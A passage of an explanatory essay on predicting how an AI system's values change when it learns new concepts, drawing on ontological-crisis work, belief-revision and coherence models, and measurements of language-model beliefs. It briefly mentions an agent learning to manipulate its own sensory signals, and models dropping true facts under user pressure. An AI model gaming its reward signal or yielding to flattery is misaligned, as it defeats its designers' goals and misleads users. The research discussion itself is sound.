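# Using computational models of belief revision to predict how AI values shift under new concepts

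## What can happen to an AI's values when its concepts change

An AI system's values depend on the concepts with which it describes the world. A robot that collects loose coins needs some concept of a coin, and a chatbot that avoids cruelty needs some concept of which creatures can suffer. Further training can change these concepts, as can a document the system reads or a line of reasoning it follows. A value that rested on the old concepts may then cover new things, split into several values, or stop making sense. Writers on AI safety have mostly treated this as a design problem, asking how an AI ought to adjust rather than predicting how it will. Logicians, philosophers of science and psychologists have built computational models of how a reasoner changes its mind, and these models might predict which values will survive a new concept, and in what form.

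### Beliefs, concepts, values and world models

A belief is a claim about the world that a system treats as true when it answers questions and acts. A concept is a category for sorting things, such as "cat" or "debt". A system's world model, which older papers call an "ontology", is the set of concepts and beliefs it uses to represent and predict its surroundings. A value is a standard that guides the system's choices. Values show most clearly when they conflict. For example, an assistant's choice between disappointing a user and misleading them shows how much weight it gives to honesty.

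All of these words come from talk about people, and whether they fit a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) is partly an empirical question. The evidence is strongest for "belief". *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) looks at whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) sets a stricter test, using 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the researchers put 16 different questions to a model, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, from one group of answers and used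 it to predict the other group. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time with highly capable models, but did much worse with weaker ones. So the word "belief" is useful for strong models, at least on yes-or-no questions. However, a model's inferred belief shifts as it reasons, and it can make more sense to attribute the belief to a single running conversation than to the model as a whole.

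For world models there is a broad definition and a narrow one. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term for an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, leave actions aside and ask only whether a network represents the current state of the world. Let w be that state, α the process that turns it into input data, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into internal activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, often a linear one, satisfies

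g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified picture of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner: w is the living room, α is the camera, and φ(w) is the robot's place on a floor plan. If g can read that place off the activations, the floor plan is in the network. To count the model as learned, Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can read the same thing straight from the input, since then the network need not have worked anything out. A single concept can be very small on this account. In one network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, a lone neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased.

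The claim that AI models have values has the least support. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines values as concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves. Ngo points out that assistants like ChatGPT often have to decide which instructions to follow and how, and that one can describe this as balancing values such as obedience, brevity and kindness. No measurements support this description, and Ngo concedes that the terminology is contentious. For forecasting, it doesn't matter whether a model really cares about kindness, provided that its choices follow that standard regularly enough to predict.

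### The problem as de Blanc stated it

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that gives a numerical score to every state in its world model. If the old model is O₀, the goal is a function U: O₀ → ℝ. The agent then comes to believe that another model, O₁, is more accurate. U doesn't score the states of O₁, so the agent can't rank its plans until those states have scores. This is an ontological crisis, in which the agent's goal is no longer well defined in its new world model.

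De Blanc's example is an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to hold some region of space at a certain temperature. In that model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, and therefore how well the agent meets its goal. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. Wei Dai's post *ontological crisis in humans* (2012) gives a comic version, in which a prankster upgrades a coin-collecting robot's world model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so it crashes when given particles.

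One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's raw sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and it might learn to manipulate its sensory signals instead. The paper offers an admittedly ad hoc method for translating old scores into a new model. It ends with a suggestion that has turned out to be more interesting for forecasting, which is that researchers should find out what "cognitive algorithms" people use to reinterpret their values, since humans go through ontological crises too.

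De Blanc wanted those algorithms in order to build agents that serve human values. But an algorithm that describes how people reinterpret values could also predict how they will reinterpret them, and every attempt to forecast value change with models of human belief revision relies on this idea. Such forecasts also assume that a procedure that fits people will fit a language model, which de Blanc did not assume. Training on human writing gives some reason to hope it will, but doesn't guarantee it.

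Dai doubts that people have such algorithms. In Dai's view, people who learn physics keep their everyday world model of selves, other people and dumb matter, and use a physics formula only when they need one, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. If that is right, the famous cases from physics are little evidence of how people translate their values, because nobody does the translation.

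Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from much the same observation. They suggest that everything people value exists in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, which is why human values can survive a major change in what people believe about atoms. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to know what happens when the high level itself shifts. That case is the hard one for forecasting, because "person", "harm" and "sentient" are all high-level concepts, and an assistant is far more likely to revise one of them than its understanding of atoms.

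### Five outcomes

A forecast has to tell apart five things that can happen to a value.

The value may carry over to the new concept. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They can still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. Arbital recommends that, by default, someone who learns that X consists of Y should feel about Y as they felt about X. This is advice about how to respond, not evidence of how often people or machines respond that way. Carrying a value over can also extend it to new cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observes that one can trace a fairly direct path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, though the men who wrote those words did not intend it.

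An AI's value may split when the concept it rests on does. "Temperature" once covered both how hot the day was and how hot it felt. Physics and neuroscience have since separated the physical quantity from the sensation, so someone who cared about temperature now has to say which they meant. A person who valued "heat" without distinguishing the heat of a chili pepper from the heat of a fire would face the same choice once they learned the difference. Armstrong calls the breakdown of the concepts on which a goal rests "model splintering". Some concepts splinter and leave only one plausible successor, and then the value carries over to it.

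A broader value may absorb an old one. For example, someone with many separate worries about what humans do to nature may become an environmentalist and come to see those worries as instances of a single concern. Ngo calls this value systematization. The old value can seem to have carried over, but it now depends on the broader one, which may override it where the two conflict. Utilitarians, for instance, start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare, so they have to accept some conclusions that conflict with those intuitions.

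An AI may lose a value if its new world model drops the concept that the value depends on. The wiki entry *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith have become obsolete, or even nonsensical. Dai is not convinced that this is a severe crisis, since a world of selves, other people and matter is the believer's world with the gods removed. That seems right about the world model as a whole, but the particular value of doing what God wants may still be lost.

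An AI might instead keep the value and reject the new belief. Many people think moral responsibility depends on a free will that is outside physics. A commenter under Dai's post notes that when these people face evidence that humans are physical systems, some deny the evidence and others redefine free will to fit it. Sokol and colleagues describe such resistance as normal when much of a person's outlook depends on a belief, and say that people would rather rationalize than give the belief up.

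People disagree about whether the fourth outcome ever happens. In the post *which values are stable under ontology*, Ngo argues that many human values will not fit a more sophisticated world model. For example, a person who values "not betting" has a problem after realizing that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis replies with the example of a child who looks forward to a cake and comes home to find that nobody baked one. The child's belief was wrong, but the child still values cake. Ruthenis adds that surviving such shifts may be what makes something a value. Another commenter answers that God differs from cake, because for a believer God's existence is what makes other things good.

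The cake example makes a good point about what people want deep down, but as a definition of a value it would not work for forecasting. If whatever disappears was never a value, no observation could count as the loss of one, and a forecast that every value will survive could not fail. It is better to judge by the system's choices. If a standard once determined what the system did in some kind of situation, but no longer does after the new concept arrives, the system has dropped that standard.

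### An invented example

Consider an AI assistant that helps people cook. The assistant and its opinions are invented. It starts with two values and a belief:

- V1: causing needless pain is wrong.
- V2: boiling shrimp alive is acceptable.
- H2: shrimp have only reflexes.

These fit together well. If shrimp have only reflexes, boiling one alive causes no pain, so V1 does not apply. The assistant then learns the concept "sentient animal", which is defined by how an animal behaves when injured, such as whether it tends the wound or gives up food to avoid a second injury. Under this concept, shrimp may feel pain. This belief, H1, contradicts H2. Once the assistant accepts H1, V1 and V2 also conflict, because a cook could kill the shrimp quickly before boiling it, which makes any pain from boiling it alive needless.

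The tutorial *ontology identification* discusses the closest parallel in the AI safety literature: what happens to the value people place on persons when they learn that minds consist of parts, and then meet a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts but not others. An agent whose goal is to make diamonds would face the same question about carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Knowing every fact about the neutrons or the chimpanzee's brain does not settle whether the old value covers the new case.

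For the cooking assistant, the five outcomes would look like this.

| Outcome | What the assistant holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| V1 carries over | Causing needless pain is wrong, and this now covers shrimp |
| V1 splits | "Pain" divides into felt suffering and the body's response to injury, and V1 has to attach to one, the other or both |
| V1 is absorbed | V1 is a special case of something broader, such as protecting the interests of sentient animals |
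| V2 is dropped | Boiling shrimp alive is no longer acceptable |
| V2 stays and H1 is rejected | What looks like pain in shrimp is reflex, and the recipe stands |

Some of these outcomes can occur together. V1 might carry over while V2 drops out, so a forecast needs to predict what happens to each value separately. A language model may also be inconsistent between conversations. It could tell a user who asks about biology that shrimp may feel pain, and still recommend boiling them alive when another user asks for a recipe.

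### Two families of model, and what a forecast is for

Two main families of model might predict how an AI's values shift under new concepts. One family, logical revision, treats a system's commitments as a set of sentences. When a new sentence contradicts some of them, the system removes enough of the old ones to restore consistency, choosing which to remove by how reluctant it is to give up each one. The standard theory is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985).

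Coherence models treat the same commitments as points in a network, with positive links between those that support each other and negative links between those that conflict. The network settles on the set of commitments that best fits these links. One example is the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which the program ECHO implements.

Both formalize what the philosopher W. V. Quine called the web of belief, in which beliefs at the edge are easy to change, while others are so connected to the rest that changing them means revising many others. Language models may not fit this picture very well. Sokol and colleagues challenged eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on well-established facts, using social pressure and general skepticism but no counterevidence. In some conversations, models gave up these facts or suspended judgment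 on them. Some earlier models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship and trust. Newer models held out longer in some cases. The experiment did not compare central beliefs with trivial ones, so models may still hold some beliefs more firmly than others, but a forecaster can't assume that a model will keep the beliefs a person would keep.

A useful forecast would be made before the system learns the new concept. It would start from a record of the system's beliefs and values and predict an outcome for each value, with a probability. It would also have to do better than simple alternatives, such as guessing that nothing will change or asking the system what it expects to think. No published study appears to have done this with either family of model on a trained AI system and then scored the result. For now, the evidence has to come from related experiments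 on how people revise their beliefs and on what happens to language models when their beliefs are changed.

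## Recording what the system believes and values before the change

To run either kind of model, a forecaster needs to know which statements the system accepts and how firmly it holds each one. A coherence network also requires the links between the statements. Researchers can get this information from a language model by asking it questions, reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or measuring its internal activations. These methods don't always give the same results, and all of them work better for beliefs about facts than for values.

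### Whether there are beliefs to record

Both families of model assume that a contradiction puts pressure on a reasoner to change something. Contradictory entries in a dictionary create no such pressure, so the assumption may not hold for a language model if it is more like a dictionary than a person.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) mainly worry that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world accurately. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining something false is not a mistake. An internal state in such a model serves its purpose if it helps to predict the next word, whether or not it is true, so on this argument it is not a belief. They also find the simplest argument for beliefs inadequate. It holds that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and that knowing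 something entails believing it. They point out that people can learn from something that has no knowledge, as when they learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow.

Further training can change what a model's internal states are for. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of that purpose, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the states can then be beliefs. They concede one difficulty, that raters reward answers they believe to be true, even if the answers are false.

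They treat coherence norms the same way. These norms require that beliefs not contradict each other and that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model that only imitates it has no reason to be consistent, but a model trained to be truthful does, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. For degrees of belief, the argument rests on a 1998 result by the philosopher James Joyce. Inaccuracy can be measured by squaring the distance between each degree of belief and the truth (1 or 0) and adding the squares. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and also 60% confident of no rain scores 0.52 whatever the weather does, while someone who is 50% confident of each scores 0.50. Joyce showed that for any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

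This argument concerns what a model ought to do, but a forecast depends on what it actually does. Hofweber and colleagues point out that an inconsistent model might be failing to be coherent or succeeding at copying its contradictory training text, and that it is hard to distinguish these cases by testing ordinary models. The argument also relies on beliefs being true or false, so it plainly covers "shrimp have only reflexes", but it covers "boiling shrimp alive is acceptable" only if moral claims can be true or false.

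A forecaster does not need a model to have beliefs in the full sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the view that people may attribute mental states to language models as long as those states are metaphysically undemanding. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for recognizing a belief inside a network: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use by the model. Coherence alone is not enough, because many internal structures may happen to satisfy it approximately. Uniformity matters a great deal for forecasting value change, since a researcher who learns to read a model's beliefs about cities will want to use the same method to read its beliefs about shrimp.

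### Measuring degrees of belief

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement p. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, as(p), and of all those that disagree, ds(p), and take

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and evasive answers the remaining 0.2, its degree of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Researchers can approximate this degree of belief by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and ignoring other phrasings. The measure reflects only how a model tends to answer, so it fails for a model that lies.

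The definition doesn't guarantee that the numbers for a statement and its negation add up to 1, and often they don't. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested this on the model Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers read the probabilities off the first token of the answer, the sum differed from 1 by 0.29 on average. When the model stated a probability in words, the average error fell to 0.12, but in 57 pairs it still gave both the statement and its negation probabilities above one half, or both below. Another system, Jev, had an average error of 0.06.

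Smolin and Wilder also find that stated probabilities are among the better measures of a model's underlying belief, especially in highly capable models. So it seems sensible to ask the model for a probability, to word the question in several ways, and to ask about the claim's negation too.

### How firmly a model holds a belief

Logicians call a belief's resistance to removal its entrenchment, and confidence is at best a rough guide to it. Sokol and colleagues distinguish how certain a belief is from how central it is in Quine's web of belief. For example, a person can be certain of what they ate for breakfast although almost none of their other beliefs depend on it.

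Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure something closer to it. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then shakier. Their measure, graded belief stability, takes each other statement x that the model does not disbelieve, and checks whether the model would still believe P given x. The stability of P is the share of these statements that P survives:

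γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

To estimate the probabilities, they trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to sort statements into true, false and neither. For the last category, they used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." To estimate Pr(P | x), they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and applied the probe to the resulting activations. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as believed.

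Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. In the typical model, confidence in a statement predicted less than half of the variation in its stability, which supports treating confidence and stability separately.

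They also tested whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "given x, P" could all belong to one coherent set of beliefs. In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly. The researchers estimated each probability separately, so small errors are enough to fail the test. To become coherent, typical pairs needed adjustments of only 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. But even a small adjustment can move a belief across the threshold, so the stability scores may be inexact even when the probabilities are nearly coherent.

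Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of equal confidence but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief wavered more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. This finding matters most for forecasting, but it is also the weakest. Only 11 of the 36 differences were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below it. The study also counted both increases and decreases in confidence as wavering.

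The size of a stability score depends on how researchers estimate it. A second method gave scores bunched near 1, though it ranked beliefs in a similar order. This matters less for logical revision, which needs only an ordering, than for a coherence network, which needs numbers. It is also unclear whether models protect their central beliefs. Sokol and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Thorne in which models sometimes protected central facts but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

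### Whether a model keeps a value when the question changes

Values need a different test, because there is often no correct answer to compare with. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) instead asks about the same issue from both sides, using 114,745 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. For example, one prompt asks a model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and its partner asks why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A second language model judges how far the two responses agree, and the average is a score from 0 (they always contradict each other) to 100 (they always agree).

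Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest among the models without extended reasoning, at about 69 and 68. Qwen3-235B scored 43, GPT-4o 25 and GPT-5 Chat 19. A version of GLM-4.5-Air with no training beyond text prediction scored 7, which fits Hofweber and colleagues' view that such a model has no reason to be consistent. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-235B's score to 57 but did not change Claude Sonnet 4's.

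Refusals complicate these scores, because Gupta and colleagues count a pair as full agreement if the model refuses both prompts and as 50 if it refuses only one. Claude Haiku 3.5 refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and exactly one in another 30%. These effects roughly cancel out, and the pairs with no refusals work out at about 71. Responses saying there isn't enough information to answer may explain more of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them to both prompts in 15% of pairs, and a model that declines to answer both prompts will look consistent. The judge's scores were also somewhat low, at 82 for a set of pairs written to agree, while human annotators gave a sample of them 99.

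A low score could mean that a model has no stable view, or only that it will argue whichever side a user asks for. In either case, a forecast has no clear starting point from which to predict a change. A high score shows that a value survives rewording, but it doesn't show that the value would survive a new concept.

The same benchmark suggests a way to compile the list of values. Gupta and colleagues used language models to extract more than 34,000 value labels from the prompts, reduced them to 1,000 by grouping similar ones, and recorded which values each model's responses expressed. Recording values from responses avoids asking the model to describe itself.

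### Building the links

For a long time, researchers drew coherence graphs by hand. In 1992 Thagard published one for a 1988 case in which the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had to judge whether an aircraft leaving an Iranian airfield was an attacking F-14 or an airliner. Thagard chose the statements, the links and the sign of each link.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that automates a related task. REFLEX had a language model explain why each possible answer to a question might be true. It then asked the same model whether each statement in the explanation was true and whether the statements implied the answer, and repeated the process for each new statement. The resulting graphs averaged more than 350 nodes per question. A separate program then changed the true or false labels as little as possible to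 remove contradictions. Consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96% on three sets of questions, while accuracy hardly changed.

Of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30% involved a missing rule. For example, when asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the system chose a lung rather than the liver because it had left out the fact that people can live with one lung. A forecaster who omits a statement like that could mispredict a value change even if every number they did record is right.

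Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether a model can build a whole graph from a single prompt. The difficulty with such a test is knowing the right answer, so they worked backwards. They started with a graph and used an algorithm to write statements that fit it:

1. Cover the links with groups of statements in which every pair is linked, and give each group its own subject, such as a room.
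2. Divide the conflicts within a group into star shapes, each with one central statement. Give the central statement a property, such as "hot", and the statements around it the opposite property, "cold".
3. Join together everything that a statement has received, and write it as a sentence.

In their example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". The second statement has a support link to "the kitchen is bright", since both concern the kitchen and don't contradict each other. The first has no link to "the kitchen is bright" because it doesn't mention the kitchen.

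Huntsman and Thomas generated 76 graphs, each with 5 to 23 statements. Half were sparse, with about 20% of statement pairs linked in a typical graph, and half were dense, with about 73% linked. They tested nine models on recovering the links. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. In the uncertain versions, statements had numbers, such as 0.619 for "hot", instead of a yes or no.

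| Model | Sparse, no uncertainty | Sparse, high uncertainty | Dense, no uncertainty | Dense, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
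| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Some models omitted or renamed statements, and the researchers corrected these errors before scoring. They discarded the few attempts in which a model invented extra statements (for example, 10 of 608 for Gemini 2.0 Flash).

The scores on sparse graphs overstate how well the models did. The scoring appears to count "no link" as one of three possible answers, in which case a model that drew no links would get about 0.8 on a typical sparse graph. The scores on dense graphs are more informative, and the best is below 0.7. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Uncertainty made little difference to the scores, but the prompt instructions were to treat anything below 0.5 as the opposite property, so the models only had to round the numbers. The experiment is therefore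 little evidence of how a model would link beliefs it is unsure of.

A bigger limitation is that these graphs treat two statements as supporting each other if they concern the same room and don't contradict each other. In a forecast, "shrimp guard their wounds" has to support "shrimp may feel pain" because the second would explain the first. Huntsman and Thomas also had ChatGPT 4 rate the links in Thagard's Vincennes graph, ten times each, and judged its ratings better than Thagard's in the four cases where the two differed most. In one of these, Thagard had marked "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off" as conflicting. ChatGPT rated them as consistent, and an F-14 can take off. But Huntsman later acknowledged that Thagard knew this and had marked them as inconsistent for technical reasons. A model that checks only for contradictions may miss conflicts that a theory of explanation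 requires.

In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) moves from artificial sentences to real disputes. One model extracts the main statements from a transcript. Another identifies which pairs are related and rates their consistency from 0 to 10, instructed to ignore whether either statement is true. Ratings vary between attempts, so Huntsman repeats the prompt, usually 25 to 50 times, and takes the median for each related pair. A program then divides the statements into two groups so that as much of the conflict as possible is between the groups.

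The method separated the two lawyers' claims in the courtroom climax of the play *Inherit the Wind*. But the division can change with the list of statements. In Thucydides' debate between the Athenians and the besieged Melians, the method put the Athenian warning that hope is unreliable in the Melian camp when the list had 12 statements, but put a similar warning in the Athenian camp when it had 20. The division also doesn't show which camp to accept. For a 2025 argument in the Oval Office about the war in Ukraine, Huntsman chose between the camps by giving priority to one statement as an established fact.

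None of these experiments built a graph that contains a model's own values. In such a graph, the model being studied should rate the links itself, as in REFLEX, because a different model's ratings would describe that model's view of what fits together.

### The cooking assistant as a network

The cooking assistant needs two more statements. E, "shrimp guard their wounds", is an observation. W, "boiling shrimp alive is wrong", is the verdict that competes with V2. The strengths and weights are invented.

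| Label | Statement | Prior strength | Present before the new concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Causing needless pain is wrong | 0.5 | Yes |
| V2 | Boiling shrimp alive is acceptable | 0.3 | Yes |
| H2 | Shrimp have only reflexes | None | Yes |
| E | Shrimp guard their wounds | Observed | Yes |
| H1 | Shrimp may feel pain | None | No |
| W | Boiling shrimp alive is wrong | None | No |

Prior strength is the support a value has apart from its links. The other statements depend on their links for support, except E, which the assistant has observed.

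| Pair | Link | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| E–H1 | Support | 0.4 | Pain would explain why an animal guards a wound |
| E–H2 | Support | 0.2 | A reflex could also explain it, though less well |
| H1–W | Support | 0.3 | Boiling can hurt an animal only if it feels pain |
| V1–W | Support | 0.4 | W applies V1 to shrimp |
| H2–V2 | Support | 0.3 | If shrimp feel nothing, boiling them alive does them no harm |
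| H1–H2 | Conflict | 0.6 | Shrimp can't both feel pain and have only reflexes |
| W–V2 | Conflict | 0.6 | They are opposite verdicts on the same act |

For a real assistant, the weights could come from repeated ratings like those Huntsman used. If 5 out of 10 is neutral, a median rating of 7 becomes a support link of 0.4, and a median rating of 2 becomes a conflict link of 0.6. The prior strengths are harder to measure. Asking about V1 and V2 under opposed framings would show whether the assistant holds them steadily, but no established method converts the result into a number like 0.5.

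The table also simplifies the reasoning. W follows from H1 and V1 together but from neither alone, and a network of pairs can only link W to each separately. Huntsman and Thomas note this weakness of standard coherence graphs and sketch a remedy that adds links among three or more statements. The rules in REFLEX can already combine several premises.

Before the new concept is introduced, the network consists of V1, V2, H2 and E, with two support links, E–H2 and H2–V2. V1 isn't connected to anything. The network contains no conflict, so a check of the assistant's consistency would find nothing wrong, and V2 would look secure. Both conflicts in the full network, and five of its seven links, involve H1 or W, which are added only with the concept "sentient animal". A researcher can ask the assistant about H1 and W in a separate conversation without retraining it, but the answers will come from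 an assistant that has already read about the new concept.

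## Describing the new concept and translating old values into it

The cooking assistant's network changed because someone added H1 and W, but the definition of "sentient animal" doesn't require those additions. A forecaster could instead have treated shrimp as a borderline case, or divided "pain" into two concepts, and the network would have had different links. So before running either family of model, a forecaster has to say what kind of change the new concept makes and what the old values might mean afterwards.

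### Thagard's grades of conceptual change

*Conceptual Revolutions* (Thagard, 1992) ranks conceptual changes roughly from mild to severe. It treats a conceptual system as a network with four main types of link, illustrated by "a canary is a kind of bird", "a beak is part of a bird", "Tweety is an instance of a canary" and the rule "canaries are yellow". The mildest changes add a single link, while the most severe rearrange the whole hierarchy of kinds. The scientific cases below are Thagard's, as reported in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022), and the value cases are illustrations.

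| Change | Scientific case | Value case |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instance | That blob in the distance is a whale | That figure in the distance is a child |
| Add a rule | Whales eat sardines | Tobacco smoke harms bystanders |
| Add a part | Whales have spleens | A mind contains "subagents" that want different things |
| Add a kind | A dolphin is a kind of whale | Debt bondage is a kind of slavery |
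| Add a concept | "Sound wave" | "Genocide", which Raphael Lemkin named in 1944 |
| Collapse a distinction | Darwin gave up the sharp line between species and varieties | Killing and letting die are the same kind of act |
| Move a concept to another branch | Darwin placed humans among the animals | Addiction is a disease and not a vice |
| Change the principle of classification | Darwin grouped living things by descent instead of form | A former believer sorts acts by whom they harm instead of by what God forbids |

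Thagard's own list has nine grades because it separates weak rules from strong ones. The book also describes two ways of adding a kind. Differentiation divides one kind into two, which can split a value that depended on the original. Coalescence puts two things that people thought were distinct under a new, broader kind, which a broader value can then refer to.

The grade shows which models can represent a change. Thagard argued that theories of belief revision can represent only the first two grades, since the others affect the hierarchy that organizes everything else. AGM, for instance, works in a fixed language. Thagard (1990) had already argued, using the history of the concept of an acid, that the organization of concepts affects how people revise their beliefs. The grade doesn't show how much a value will change. A soldier who learns that the figure in the distance is a child has only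 added an instance, but this may matter more to the soldier than a higher-grade change, such as reclassifying whales.

Bozdag and De Benedetto reply with a logic that revises the network of concepts. Suppose a system classifies whales as fish and learns that they are mammals. The logic first adds the new link and any links that follow from it, such as "whales are animals" if mammals are animals. It then keeps only consistent parts of the result. A concept can't belong to two kinds unless one falls under the other, so "whales are fish" and "whales are mammals" can't both stay. The logic covers every grade except the last, which changes how people interpret the hierarchy but not the links in it. It contains no values, so a forecaster would have to add them, for example by recording that the system cares more about mammals than about fish.

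For some forecasts, a coarser scale might be enough, such as the one in Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, which distinguishes revising a belief, transforming a mental model and shifting a concept to another category. The distinction between modest and radical concept learning matters more in practice. Following earlier work, Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, call learning modest if the learner could fully express the new concept with concepts they already have, and radical if they could not. They discuss a physics student who meets "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once, and learns how the terms relate before having a definition for any of them.

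"Sentient animal" is a modest addition to the cooking assistant's concepts, because the assistant already has the concepts of wounds, food and avoidance. A forecaster can therefore describe the new concept to it in familiar words and ask what would follow. The forecaster can't ask this about a radical concept until the system has learned that concept.

### De Blanc's translation method

We can know the grade of a change without knowing how much a system will care about a case that its old concepts did not cover. De Blanc's method calculates this amount by translating old scores into a new model. It applies to finite-state models, in which the world has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ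 gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The method has three steps:

1. Look for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. Also look for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse.
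2. Choose the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the answer back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.
3. Score each new state by averaging the scores of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then the old function U.

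In the second step, the maps minimize the quantity

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It equals zero when the two match, and it becomes large when q gives little probability to something that is common under p. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all the columns of each matrix. The first two terms measure how well the old model imitates the new one, and the last two the reverse. (The observation terms here follow de Blanc's explanation in words, since the matrices in the printed formula have the wrong dimensions to multiply.)

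De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which scores 1, and everywhere else scores 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies the same map to an agent whose goal is to stand in the third of the four places.

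| New place | Old place it maps to | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

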